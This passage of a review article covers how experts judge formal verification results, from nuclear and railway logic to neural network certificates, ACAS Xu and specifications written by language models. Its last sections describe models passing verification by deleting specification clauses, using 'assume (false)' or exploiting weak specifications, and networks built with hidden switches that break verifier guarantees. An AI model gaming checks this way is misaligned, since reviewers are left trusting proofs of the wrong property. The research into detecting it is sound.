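This holds for every train that obeys the speed limit. It also excludes the maintenance vehicle, which never passed the sensor, so the verifier would not have produced the second counterexample and would have reported success for a crossing with the same fault. The speed assumption is safer because it states only what the signalling engineer was asked to confirm.

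Each added assumption increases the risk that a proof won't apply, even if the assumption is well worded. Suppose a proof relies on ten assumptions, each of which fails independently on one day in 1,000. At least one of them will then be false on about 1 percent of days (1 − 0.999¹⁰), or between three and four days a year. The proof guarantees nothing on those days, though an accident won't necessarily happen. Assumptions can also combine to exclude the situation the property is about, so the team should repeat its vacuity checks after adding one.

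As a further safeguard, the team can keep the faulty version of the design after repairing a real fault, and rerun the verifier on that version whenever it adds an assumption. If the verifier no longer finds the fault, the new assumption has excluded it. The team can also remove assumptions one at a time and drop any that the proof doesn't need.

Dismissals that rest on assumptions about human behaviour deserve particular suspicion. In one example, which Pakonen simplified and disguised, a safety function chooses between a high and a low target value. The operator should be able to reset the target to the low value once the temperature is back to normal. In the counterexample, the operator presses reset while the temperature is still high. When the temperature returns to normal, the early reset switches off a signal that the change depends on, so the target stays high. The operator then can't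 lower it until the temperature has fallen further. Pakonen calls pressing reset so early counterintuitive and questionable, but he counts the case as a design issue rather than dismissing it.

### Sorting violations in nuclear plants and on railways

The state-owned research centre VTT has checked control logic for Finnish nuclear plants since 2008. By 2020 it had found 66 confirmed design issues, some of which led to redesigns. Pakonen breaks them down as follows, with some issues in more than one group:

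- 22 could set off equipment when nothing called for it.
- 20 depended on very exact timing, on the scale of milliseconds.
- 18 had improper or badly timed operator actions as a main cause.
- 8 came from the interaction of several systems.
- 5 could freeze the logic permanently in one state.

The possible consequences ranged from a failed periodic test to the loss of a safety function. Many of the scenarios were unlikely or counterintuitive, especially in systems that had already been through basic testing, so an expert who dismissed traces for looking strange would have missed some of them. A later thesis, *Practical solutions for the model-checking of fault-tolerant instrumentation and control system logics*, reports over a hundred issues in total, including some from rail projects. These figures count only confirmed issues, not counterexamples caused by mistakes in the model or the property.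 Reviewers can practise on disguised versions of real cases in Pakonen's *Examples of I&C design issues found with model checking*, which hides each counterexample until the reader clicks a link.

Some information about false alarms comes from British railways. An *interlocking* is the system that prevents signals and points (the movable rails at a junction) from being set in unsafe ways. SafeCap, a verification tool, checks the programs of computer-based interlockings against 55 signalling principles, for example that points move only when the track over them is clear. *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) reports on its use for 26 interlockings. Six were trials, in which SafeCap consistently found the known errors, including some planted deliberately. The other 20 were live projects.

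A formal-methods expert adjusts the tool, and an experienced railway expert leads the work of sorting the violations it reports. They fall into four categories:

- *Errors* are straightforward mistakes that need correcting.
- *Vulnerabilities* are violations that cannot occur at present because something else prevents them, but that a change to seemingly unrelated data could make possible.
- *Intentional violations* break a principle at one location for a good reason, for example to let a train couple to another.
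- *False positives* are reports where no violation exists.

The category of vulnerabilities is a useful addition to the three questions. An expert may be right that an event cannot occur today, but a later change to the station could make it possible. Recording the violation as a vulnerability, rather than deleting it from the report, warns the next designer.

Some false positives arise because interlocking programs omit redundant checks. If several sets of points always move together, the program may check only the last section of track that locks them. If that section is free, the others must be too, because the program locks them all at the same time and frees the last one last. A tool that examines each rule separately reports a violation. Iliasov and colleagues remove such reports by narrowing the property and then proving the missing inference separately, so that the dismissal doesn't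 rest on an unproved assumption. The proof covers only facts about the program, so someone still has to confirm that the points shown on the plan as moving together are wired that way on the track.

SafeCap checks about 50 rules against roughly 10,000 possible state changes in a typical interlocking, which makes about 500,000 separate proofs. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the provable ones fail and produce a false positive, which still allows up to 50 false alarms per interlocking before anyone groups related ones. An interlocking with five real errors could therefore have up to ten times as many false alarms as real errors. Iliasov and colleagues don't report how many violations fell into each category, so the share of reports that were real errors can't be calculated.

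In 2021, SafeCap supplemented manual checking and testing but did not replace them. In *The SafeCap trajectory*, Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe changes they made after using the tool, by then formally approved for the UK railway, in many commercial projects. They believe it is often impossible to work out all the requirements for such a tool in advance.

### The Bosch study

The experts in Finland and Britain had specialists to help them interpret the results. Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023), in *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, studied whether a program could provide some of this help. They surveyed 41 automotive engineers at Bosch and then ran a before-and-after test with 13 engineers who knew formal methods.

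The study concerned systems made of components. Each component has a *contract*, which states what it assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. A model checker tests whether the components' contracts together ensure the system's contract. If they don't, the engineers call the specifications inconsistent and have to find which ones are wrong.

In the survey, 30 of the 41 engineers considered it at least slightly hard to identify inconsistent specifications. Of the 39 with an opinion, 30 considered it hard to understand the cause of an inconsistency, including seven of the 11 self-rated experts in formal methods. One verification expert wrote that the key question is "whether the model or the specification is wrong", which one often can't answer from the specification alone. Still, 34 engineers thought formal methods at least probably usable in real projects,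 and 23 said they could definitely imagine using them if the notation were easier to understand. One safety engineer warned that writing correct specifications is the harder part, and that making a flawed specification consistent brings no benefit.

The explanations in the test came from a program that works in several steps:

1. An engineer translates the requirements into contracts by hand.
2. The program turns the contracts into a model and a formula, and runs a model checker.
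3. If the check fails, the program finds the specifications in the formula that conflict, the parts of them responsible, and the components they belong to.
4. It marks the states and variables in the counterexample where the conflict appears.
5. It writes a short explanation in structured English, and an engineer decides what to change.

The test included an electronic power steering system with two channels, one of which should be in charge while the other stands by. The explanation listed the two conflicting guarantees and showed that the primary channel was passive in the third state of the trace, where it should have been in charge.

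The engineers first analysed a simple airbag system using the model checker's raw output. Within fifteen days they watched a video about the explanations and then used an explanation to analyse the steering system, a real Bosch product.

| Engineers, out of 13, who | Raw output, airbag system | Explanation, steering system |
|---|---|---|
| Thought they understood the output | 6 | 12 |
| Identified both components at fault | 8 | 10 |
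| Identified all the inconsistent specifications | 4 | 9 |
| Gave the correct reason | 4 | 11 |
| Proposed a correct fix | 4 | 9 |
| Agreed that the output made them confident | 6 | 13 |

These results are encouraging, but no control group saw raw output both times, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from the video. Before the study began, Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2021) acknowledged in *A User-Study Protocol for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* that their design might not support comparisons or general conclusions. They thought it too ambitious to find 30 to 40 suitable engineers within one company.

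Using two systems probably put the explanations at a disadvantage, since seven engineers found the steering system difficult, while 11 found the airbag system not difficult. The researchers had also highlighted the inconsistent specifications in the raw output, which the model checker doesn't do.

On the other hand, the explanation states which specifications conflict, so an engineer could identify them just by reading it. Proposing a fix is a better test of understanding. The number of correct fixes rose from four to nine, but the sample is small. In the best case for the explanations, five engineers improved and nobody got worse. If each change was equally likely to be for better or worse, all five would go in the same direction one time in 16.

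Much of the study measured opinions. All 13 engineers agreed that the explanations save time, but they took part remotely, so the researchers could not reliably time their work. The engineers also knew that the researchers had developed the explanations, which may have made their answers more favorable, although they answered anonymously. Only four of the nine engineers with an opinion were positive about using the explanations in their own projects, mainly because the approach didn't fit their existing tools and processes.

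The test also left out the hardest part of reviewing a counterexample, which is deciding whether it is a false alarm. Both systems contained a real inconsistency, and the engineers knew that something was wrong. They also all had at least some knowledge of formal methods. It therefore remains unclear how well a signalling engineer or a clinician would answer the second and third questions.

### Students who saw counterexamples

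The study of Alloy students that Alcino Cunha presented at Dagstuhl was larger and had a control group. In *Assessing the impact of hints in learning formal specification*, Cunha, Macedo and colleagues gave 85 computing students a one-page guide to Alloy and ten minutes to study it. The students then used Alloy4Fun, a website for practising Alloy, to correct 12 formulas that each had one error, with five minutes for each formula. One requirement was that every image is posted by one user, but the formula said at most one, so an image that nobody posted is a counterexample.

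The researchers randomly assigned the students to four groups. One got no hints. The others got the location of the error, a picture of a counterexample, or an English description of what the wrong formula required. A week later, all the students wrote 12 new formulas without hints.

| Hint | Students | Average solved with hints | Average solved a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
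| Location of the error | 25 | 9.1 | 4.8 |
| Counterexample | 19 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| English description | 20 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

The groups' scores a week later did not differ significantly. In the first session, the counterexamples were about as helpful as no hint, even though the researchers had picked small, clear ones and told the students whether the correct formula should allow or forbid each one. Because of a technical fault, some students saw the wrong picture in three of the 12 tasks, but leaving out the half of the tasks that contained those three didn't change the conclusions.

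The students therefore already had the kind of verdict a domain expert would provide, and still couldn't turn it into a correct formula. Experienced engineers would probably do better than beginners. But the result suggests that a pilot or pharmacist shouldn't be expected to propose the repair, and that an engineer who has heard the verdict may still get the repair wrong. The engineer should bring the expert a trace that one version of the formula, old or new, allows and the other rules out.

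A team also cannot simply use the hint that worked, which was the location of the error. The researchers could point to the error because they already knew the correct formula, but with a new requirement, nobody has a correct formula to compare against.

Counterexamples may be more useful when shown several at a time and earlier in the process. *Right or Wrong* (2024) cites one study in which Alloy users struggled to refine a formula using only pictures of scenarios, and another in which novices who saw a few valid and invalid scenarios before writing better understood what the formula should express. For the level crossing, the signalling engineer could sort a handful of traces into valid and invalid before anyone writes the property. The traces could include an express train, a maintenance vehicle that starts past the sensor, and a vehicle that crosses while the road is closed.

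## Reviewing input ranges and properties for neural networks

A signalling engineer can recognise the trains and barriers in a counterexample, but an expert reviewing an image classifier has to judge a property about distances between pictures.

A *neural network* computes its output using thousands or millions of numbers, which training adjusts until the outputs match a set of examples. Nobody writes rules for telling a handwritten 3 from a 5, so there are none to turn into a specification. Chechik and colleagues report that Ekaterina Komendantskaya of Heriot-Watt University told the Dagstuhl seminar this is known as the problem of "a missing spec".

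Researchers often fall back on a property that requires no knowledge of the subject. *Local robustness* means that a classifier gives the same answer for every input within a fixed distance of a given input. For a classifier *f*, a picture *x*₀ and a distance ε, it looks like this:

for all *x*, if ‖*x* − *x*₀‖ ≤ ε, then *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*₀)

The bars stand for a measure of distance, commonly the largest change in any single pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a maximum distance of 0.1 lets every pixel change by up to 0.1. The property became popular because changes too small for people to see sometimes make an accurate network change its answer. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that fails to recognise pedestrians.

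The real requirement is that the classifier agree with a competent human. If *h*(*x*) is the label such a person would give, it says:

for every picture *x* that people can label, *f*(*x*) = *h*(*x*)

Local robustness gives this result near *x*₀ only if the classifier is right about *x*₀ and every picture within the distance has the same true label as *x*₀. Then *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*₀) = *h*(*x*₀) = *h*(*x*). Anyone can check the label of *x*₀. The second condition is a domain assumption (K in the earlier notation) about human judgment, so the verifier can't check it.

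If the assumption is false, the proof can guarantee a wrong answer. Suppose people label *x*₀ a 3, but some picture *x* within the distance looks like a 5 to them. A classifier that labels *x*₀ correctly and is locally robust there must also mislabel *x* as a 3.

Local robustness on its own is also easy to achieve. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, point out that a classifier that gives every picture the same label is perfectly robust. Such a classifier satisfies its specification trivially, like the sorting program that always returns an empty list.

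### A certified digit classifier

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known demonstration that this happens to real classifiers. It uses MNIST, a standard collection of small grey pictures of handwritten digits. Other researchers had built a classifier and proved that, for 87 percent of the test pictures, it gives the correct digit after any change to the picture within a distance of 0.4.

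A distance of 0.4 is large. If ink is 1 and background is 0, an alteration can fade the old strokes to 0.6 and draw new ones at 0.4. At a distance of 0.5, every picture in the collection could be altered into the same uniformly grey picture. A classifier can give the grey picture only one label, so all the pictures with a valid certificate would have to show the same digit. Since there are ten digits, certifying 87 percent of the pictures would be impossible.

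Tramèr and colleagues looked for alterations that change which digit people see. Their program took a test picture, searched the training pictures for the closest one showing a different digit (after small shifts and rotations), and moved the test picture towards it as far as the distance limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered pictures by hand, using an image editor that enforced the same limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and original digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70 percent of them agreed on a new label.

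| Alteration | Share of pictures that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| None | 0 percent |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by program | 21 percent |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by hand | 26 percent |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by program | 37 percent |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by hand | 88 percent |
| Any change to a few pixels (about 26 on average when successful), by program | 55 percent |

On the 100 pictures that the program had altered by up to 0.4, the certified classifier gave the original label 96 percent of the time, close to what the proof guaranteed. But it agreed with people on only 63 percent of them (the article's introduction gives 60 percent). On the pictures altered by hand, it agreed with people 12 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. Tramèr and colleagues stress that the proof is mathematically correct.

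They also compared classifiers on the pictures that people had relabelled. When the program had altered these pictures by up to 0.4, a classifier with no special training for robustness agreed with people on 51 percent of them, while one of the most robust classifiers agreed on 8 percent. When the researchers trained a series of classifiers to withstand larger and larger alterations, agreement with people fell. Optimising for the specification therefore made the classifiers worse at this part of the requirement. The ordinary classifier isn't better overall, because it is more easily fooled by changes that people don't notice.

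A good test score did not reveal the problem because the standard test pictures are clean and centred, and none looks like a half-faded 3 with a 5 drawn over it. A classifier can therefore rely on clues that work only in that collection. In MNIST, for instance, the number of bright pixels predicts an 8 fairly well, even after changes of 0.4, but it has little to do with what makes an 8. Shifting and rotating the training pictures helped somewhat, but classifiers trained to withstand large alterations still agreed with people less often than the ordinary one.

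The percentages come from 100 pictures altered automatically and 50 altered by hand, all of digits, but a few clear cases are enough to show that the assumption behind the certificate was false. At a distance of 0.4, alterations made by hand succeeded more than twice as often as automatic ones. This suggests that a team can review a distance limit by giving reviewers an image editor and asking them to change what a picture shows without exceeding the limit. If the reviewers fail on all 50 of a random sample of pictures, the team can be 95 percent confident that similar reviewers would succeed on no more than about 6 percent of pictures.

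### Why a perfect distance is as hard to build as a perfect classifier

A team could choose a smaller distance, but then the proof would cover fewer of the changes that should make no difference. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with two altered versions of a goldfinch photograph. One replaces the bird with a pineapple, and the other adds barely visible random noise. Both are equally far from the original by a standard measure that combines the changes in all the pixels, so any distance that covers the noise also covers the pineapple.

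A better measure would put every picture of a goldfinch closer to this one than any picture of something else. More precisely, for any picture *x*, any *x*₁ with the same true label and any *x*₂ with a different one, it would satisfy:

distance(*x*, *x*₁) < distance(*x*, *x*₂)

Such a measure would make it easy to build a perfect classifier. For digits, one could store one correctly labelled picture of each digit and give every new picture the label of the closest one. A new picture of a 3 would be closer to the stored 3 than to the other nine pictures, so it would be labelled correctly. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, one can define the distance between two pictures as 0 if they have the same label and 1 otherwise. The two problems are therefore equally hard, and someone who could solve either would hardly need local robustness.

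Later work has changed the verification tools more than the property they check. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) report in *Vehicle* that specialised verifiers can now prove properties of networks with up to millions of neurons. But Cordeiro and colleagues still describe small regions around known examples as the most common way to define which inputs a specification covers. For most tasks, nobody has a precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will encounter.

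This approach can also disappoint in practice. Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024), in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, trained a small network to find the centre of a Lego road in a robot's camera picture. They wanted to prove that slight changes to the picture would barely change the network's answer. Several verifiers couldn't process the network or gave no verdict. When each pixel could change by 0.001, another tool put the centre's horizontal position between 9 and 107 in a picture 112 pixels wide. With changes of 0.01, the bounds covered the whole picture. The tool may have overestimated the range, but bounds this wide are no use for steering a robot. Even a successful proof would have covered only pictures close to those the researchers had collected, and they list the lack of real guarantees for unseen data among their lessons.

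### ACAS Xu and the limits of a single answer

Specifications are easier to write when each input has a meaning of its own, such as a speed. One example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its developers calculated a huge table of advice for different situations, and researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the space. The networks receive the distance to another aircraft, the angles between the two and their speeds. Once a second, the system gives one of five pieces of advice: a left or right turn at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, or "clear of conflict" (no turn needed).

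The engineers who designed the software knew the field, and they wrote the specification for the networks as nine properties. These properties are now the oldest benchmark for neural network verifiers. Cordeiro and colleagues describe one that a pilot could read and agree with: if the other aircraft is directly ahead and moving towards the drone, the network will not advise "clear of conflict".

It concerns only a single answer, however. Whether the aircraft collide depends on a long series of answers, because each turn changes the situation that the network sees a second later. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole loop. They made assumptions that favour the system, including perfect sensors, a drone that follows all advice instantly, and another aircraft that flies straight at a constant speed. Their method works backwards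 from a collision:

1. Round positions, speeds and headings, so that the networks can receive only a limited number of different inputs.
2. List the rounded situations that count as a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart. The first attempt had 1,267,200 cases.
3. For each case, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and keep the positions in which a network would have given the advice that leads there.
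4. Repeat until no positions remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (about 10 nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active.
5. Replay any encounter that gets this far on the original networks, without rounding.

The search usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute, and the original networks also failed in that encounter. In one encounter, the system commands a turn as soon as the other aircraft comes within range, but the drone is too slow to get away. In another, a faster aircraft approaches from behind while the drone is already moving out of its path. The system turns the drone back into that path, causing a collision.

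The speeds came from the range used in training, up to 1,200 feet per second for both aircraft, and a domain expert might object that nobody flies that fast near small drones. In the United States, for example, aircraft below 10,000 feet must generally stay under 250 knots, or about 420 feet per second. But adding that limit as an assumption would not make the system safe, because Bak and Tran also found a collision with an aircraft flying at 390 feet per second. In that encounter, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the other aircraft passes directly behind the drone, and the angle to it jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. Both numbers mean the same direction, but the network receives them as opposite extremes of its input range.

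In 150 million randomly simulated encounters at equal altitude, the slowest aircraft involved in a near collision was flying at 928 feet per second. An expert who saw only these results might have wrongly concluded that the system fails only against very fast aircraft.

Experts also have to decide what the requirement is. Developers often evaluate collision-avoidance systems by comparing the number of near collisions with and without the system. A system can reduce near collisions and still cause some collisions that would not have happened otherwise. Regulators may accept this tradeoff, as they do for some medicines with dangerous side effects, but neither the nine properties nor a proof of them can determine whether it is acceptable.

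Bak and Tran did prove safety for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. Few drones fly that fast, since 1,000 feet per second (about 590 knots) is faster than airliners cruise. The proof also applies only to a system that rounds its inputs in the same way as the one they analyzed. The networks were an early prototype, so the unsafe encounters are not evidence about later versions of ACAS Xu.

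### The network that runs is not the network in the proof

Most proofs about neural networks treat the arithmetic as exact. Computers round numbers, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. In a common number format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes out as 0, because the format can't represent 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it to 2⁵³. In the order 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, the same sum gives 1. Graphics processors often perform additions in an unpredictable order, so the same machine may give slightly different answers to the same input.

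Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that someone can use a sum that gives 0 on one machine and 1 on another as a hidden switch. They built networks that use such switches to detect the number format or the order of operations and change their answers accordingly. Every verifier they tested gave guarantees that these networks violated in use. The proofs about the exact network could be correct, but the assumption that the computer carries out the calculation faithfully (C in the earlier notation) was false.

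An attacker has to tamper with the network to create such a switch, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary networks often behave this way. But smaller differences arise without an attacker. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study that found a 6 percent difference in accuracy when it considered the whole path from the camera to the network's answer, including camera noise and image processing.

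A pilot or doctor can't be expected to notice when rounding makes a network behave differently from the version in the proof. An engineer should record the hardware, number format and software that the proof assumes, and check the network again if any of them changes. Whole-number arithmetic avoids some of these differences because the order of additions doesn't affect the total, as long as the total fits in the number format. Bak and Tran's method avoids others by running the network on each rounded input instead of reasoning about an idealised version.

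### Properties in the terms of the problem

A sensible property can become unreadable by the time it reaches a verifier. Networks work best with inputs on a standard scale, so engineers convert measurements in metres or milligrams to numbers between 0 and 1. VNN-LIB, the standard language for verification queries, also needs a separate line for almost everything. Cordeiro and colleagues show a one-line formula for local robustness that becomes a query of a couple of thousand lines.

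Vehicle is a language and tool that lets people write the property in the original units. Daggitt and colleagues demonstrate it with a simple model of a car in a crosswind. The road is 6 metres wide, and the car's position is its distance from the centre line. A neural network receives the last two sensor readings and corrects the car's sideways speed. The requirement is that the car never leaves the road, given two domain assumptions:

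- The wind speed never shifts by more than 1 per time step.
- The sensor is never off by more than 0.25 metres.

If *x* is the current reading, *y* the previous one and *c* the network's correction, the property for the network is:

if |*x*| ≤ 3.25 and |*y*| ≤ 3.25, then |*c* + 2*x* − *y*| < 1.25

The limit of 3.25 is half the width of the road plus the sensor error. The car moved by about *x* − *y* in the last step, so without a correction or a change in the wind it would next be at about *x* + (*x* − *y*) = 2*x* − *y*. Sensor errors can change this estimate by up to 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 metres, and the wind can add another 1 metre. The prediction including the correction must therefore stay within 3 − 0.75 − 1 = 1.25 metres of the centre.

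An expert on cars or weather could question these numbers. For example, if gusts can shift the wind by 1.5, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.75, and the proof for 1.25 no longer guarantees that the car stays on the road. In the query that Vehicle sends to the verifier, 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625, which the expert would be unlikely to connect with the edge of a road. Vehicle also converts counterexamples back to the original units, so the expert can judge them using the questions from the previous section.

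Daggitt and colleagues argue that experts who know nothing about machine learning could read and check such specifications, but don't report testing this with any. A formula like the one above would still need an explanation, so it may be better to have the expert review the two assumptions and an engineer do the arithmetic. The researchers also call their example a toy and acknowledge that Vehicle is hard to apply to vision or language, where nobody can define correctness clearly.

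Komendantskaya told the Dagstuhl seminar that formal specification is best suited to cases where people already know a limit, such as a critical dose or distance. If a network sets the dose for the infusion pump, a pharmacist can supply the maximum dose for a patient's weight without knowing how the network works.

### Limits from people and specifications from data

Researchers can measure a limit that no one can state in words. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) starts from the rule that if a change to a picture doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the system's either. About 2,000 people classified altered pictures, and the results were used to set the range of alterations that a vision system must withstand. The range is therefore based on when people start to change their answers, rather than on a guess at a fixed distance.

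The measurement depends on who takes part. Most people can tell whether a blurred photograph shows a car, but only a radiologist can say how much blur hides a hairline fracture on an X-ray, so a hospital would need new experiments with radiologists. The results are also averages over the pictures tested, so a blur that leaves most cars recognisable may still hide a distant cyclist.

Another approach is to learn the specification from data. *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) divides the possible inputs into boxes by grouping examples with similar outputs. For numerical predictions, each box becomes a rule that the network's output must lie within one standard deviation of the average for the examples in that box. The paper compares these rules with human-written ones for a network that predicts the speed of a mobile data connection from four earlier measurements. Under the human-written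 rules, a steady rise or fall continues and a stable speed stays the same.

| Rules | Share of test cases covered | Share of covered cases in which the real outcome obeyed the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 42 percent | 90 percent |
| Learned by AutoSpec | Nearly 100 percent | 72 percent |

The experts' rules were correct more often than the learned rules but covered less than half of the cases. For two other tasks, with 78 and 4,096 inputs, the experts couldn't write any rules. The learned rules covered almost all cases, but the true outcomes violated them in more than a quarter of cases, so a network that predicted those outcomes perfectly would fail verification.

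Jin and colleagues also attach a statistical guarantee of accuracy to each rule, which reviewers could easily misread because it counts every example outside the rule's box as correct. A rule that covers one example in 1,000 and is always wrong about it would have an accuracy of 99.9 percent. Reviewers should ask how often a rule is right when it applies.

Learned rules can preserve past mistakes, just as a specification copied from an old system can. If the data come from a hospital that routinely gave too little pain relief, the rules will require a network to do the same. Experts could review the rules, which are fairly readable when there are only four inputs, but the study doesn't test this.

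Matthew Dwyer of the University of Virginia described a related idea at the Dagstuhl seminar. The team first writes the requirement in ordinary words, using a glossary of terms for what a picture may show, and then trains a model that generates pictures matching the description. The team runs the system on these pictures and checks its responses. This produces tests instead of a proof, but it lets a domain expert review the range of inputs by looking at pictures. For example, a driver could say whether pictures generated for "a pedestrian is crossing in the rain" look right and which kinds of rain are missing.

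### Aviation's trial on bearings

In *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the European aviation regulator EASA summarises its 2023 report with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace. The two organisations applied formal methods to a neural network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing in an aircraft. Maintenance crews use the estimate on the ground, so a mistake would not immediately endanger a flight. The project found that formal methods can provide evidence about stability, robustness and intended behaviour for certification, but that the tools need further development before they can handle large networks.

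EASA's summary focuses on what the methods can check and does not assign anyone to judge the input ranges or counterexamples. A maintenance engineer would be a natural choice for this network. Suppose the property says that a 2 percent change in vibration must not change the estimate by more than ten hours. The engineer may know that the sensor's readings vary by 2 percent anyway, which makes the property reasonable, or that a 2 percent rise is the first sign of a crack in this type of bearing, in which case the network ought to react. The engineer could also recognise that a counterexample is unrealistic because it combines heavy vibration with a temperature that only a stationary bearing would have.

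Reviewers should also agree on what they mean by "robustness". In slides about the project, Cofer (2023) uses the word for how a system responds to inputs near the boundary of its intended operating conditions, and compares this with the tests of abnormal inputs in DO-178C. Local robustness concerns small changes to an input that may lie well inside those conditions. A safety engineer who reads "robustness proved" in a report could easily assume the proof covers extreme cold.

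Detailed rules for machine learning in aviation are still to come. EASA chose drone collision avoidance with ACAS Xu as one of three test cases for a follow-up project. *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, a conference talk (Kirov, 2026), described the industry standard for certifying machine learning on aircraft as still under development.

Few of these proposals have been tried with the people who would have to use them:

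| Proposal | What people review or supply | Trial with people |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu properties | Rules about single pieces of advice | The system's own engineers wrote them |
| Vehicle (Daggitt and colleagues) | Properties and counterexamples in original units | None reported |
| Limits from perception (*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*) | Labels for altered pictures | About 2,000 participants, on general image recognition |
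| Learned rules (Jin and colleagues) | Boxes of inputs with allowed outputs | People wrote competing rules but did not review the learned ones |
| ForMuLA (EASA) | Evidence about stability, robustness and intended behaviour | An industrial case, with no reported test of how well experts review |

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious proposal would extend verification from single networks to the effects of whole AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues call for a world model that describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that says which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification in the model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't. The British research agency ARIA has funded work on the idea through its Safeguarded AI programme.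 The approach would require people to approve far more assumptions than they would for one road or one bearing. Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and that nobody can model or measure things like the human body precisely enough to prove that an action is harmless. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) replied that the approach is meant for particular, well-defined uses, and that a world model can include uncertainty instead of describing everything exactly. This is a reasonable answer for a power grid, whose engineers already have models and safety limits, but it leaves general-purpose assistants without a specification. Chechik and colleagues record that in September 2025 Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University submitted an open problem to the Dagstuhl seminar, asking what one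 would even verify about ChatGPT.

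## Reviewing specifications written by language models

Language models can now write both programs and their specifications, and the specifications usually look right. Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to translate requirements for robots that work alongside people into a timed temporal logic (*Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, 2026). Of the resulting formulas, 95.8 percent had correct syntax, but only 77.8 percent had the right meaning. About 18 percent therefore had correct syntax but the wrong meaning, an error that a syntax checker cannot detect.

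Yang and colleagues report much lower scores for models from late 2025 on 164 programming exercises in Rocq. The best model produced 46 specifications that passed their tests (28 percent), and the worst produced two. These low scores reflect the difficulty of the proofs more than the quality of the specifications, because a failed proof counted against the specification. When the best model tried to prove that specifications written by human specialists accept the known correct outputs, it succeeded for only 50 of the 164.

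### Cheap proofs

Proofs used to take people a lot of work, and someone who struggled for weeks to prove a property had many chances to notice that it was the wrong one. A language model may finish the proof in minutes, without anyone having to think about the specification.

A weak specification makes the proof even easier. Suppose a model has to write a sorting program, its specification and the proof. The specification requires the output to be in order and to contain the same items as the input, but the verifier can't establish the second clause. The model can work out the missing loop invariant or delete the clause. Either change removes the error message, but deleting the clause is easier. Even a model that never weakens a specification may misread the requirement and repeat the mistake in both the program and the specification, which then agree. A working group at the Dagstuhl seminar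 raised this concern about using one model for both and, according to Chechik and colleagues, saw a need for different models that can check each other.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, measured how easy proofs had become to produce. They gave nine language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for a program and a proof for each. At least one model succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) and 27 percent in Lean. On the easier task of completing the proof for an existing Dafny program, the success rate had risen from 68 to 96 percent in about a year.

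The researchers did not let the models change the specifications, and they screened the answers for tricks such as "assume (false)", a command that makes the verifier accept whatever follows. These precautions are sensible for any team, but they only help if the specification is right. A language model had translated many of the benchmark's specifications from one formal language to another, and a model had also compared the translations with the originals. Bursuc and colleagues then inspected a random sample of successful answers by hand, five for each language and source, or at most 125 in total. About 9 percent of the specifications were too weak, and another 15 percent were poor translations.

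A sample of successes probably overstates how common weak specifications are. If 5 percent of all specifications were weak, and models solved all of those but only half of the rest, weak specifications would make up 5/(5 + 47.5), or 9.5 percent, of the successes. The same bias affects any project that keeps whatever passes the verifier.

Bursuc and colleagues reported 4,006 Lean tasks separately because their specifications were weaker and allowed more trivial solutions. At least one model solved 42 percent of these, compared with 27 percent of the other Lean tasks. The two groups came from different sources, so the weaker specifications may not explain the whole gap.

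### Looking for a trivial program

A team can also use a model's ability to find shortcuts to test a specification. Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024) did this in *AlphaVerus*, a system that used Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model, to translate Dafny programs into Verus. The system reused its accepted translations as examples for the next round, so one bad translation could lead to more in later rounds.

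To prevent this, the system had three filters. The first rejected programs that contained forbidden commands. In the second, a model compared each translation with the Dafny original. In the third, the exploit step, a model received only the translated specification and wrote up to 32 simple programs meant to satisfy it without performing the intended task, for example by returning an empty array. If the verifier accepted one of them, the system discarded the specification. Unlike a mutation check, the exploit step doesn't require a correct program to start from.

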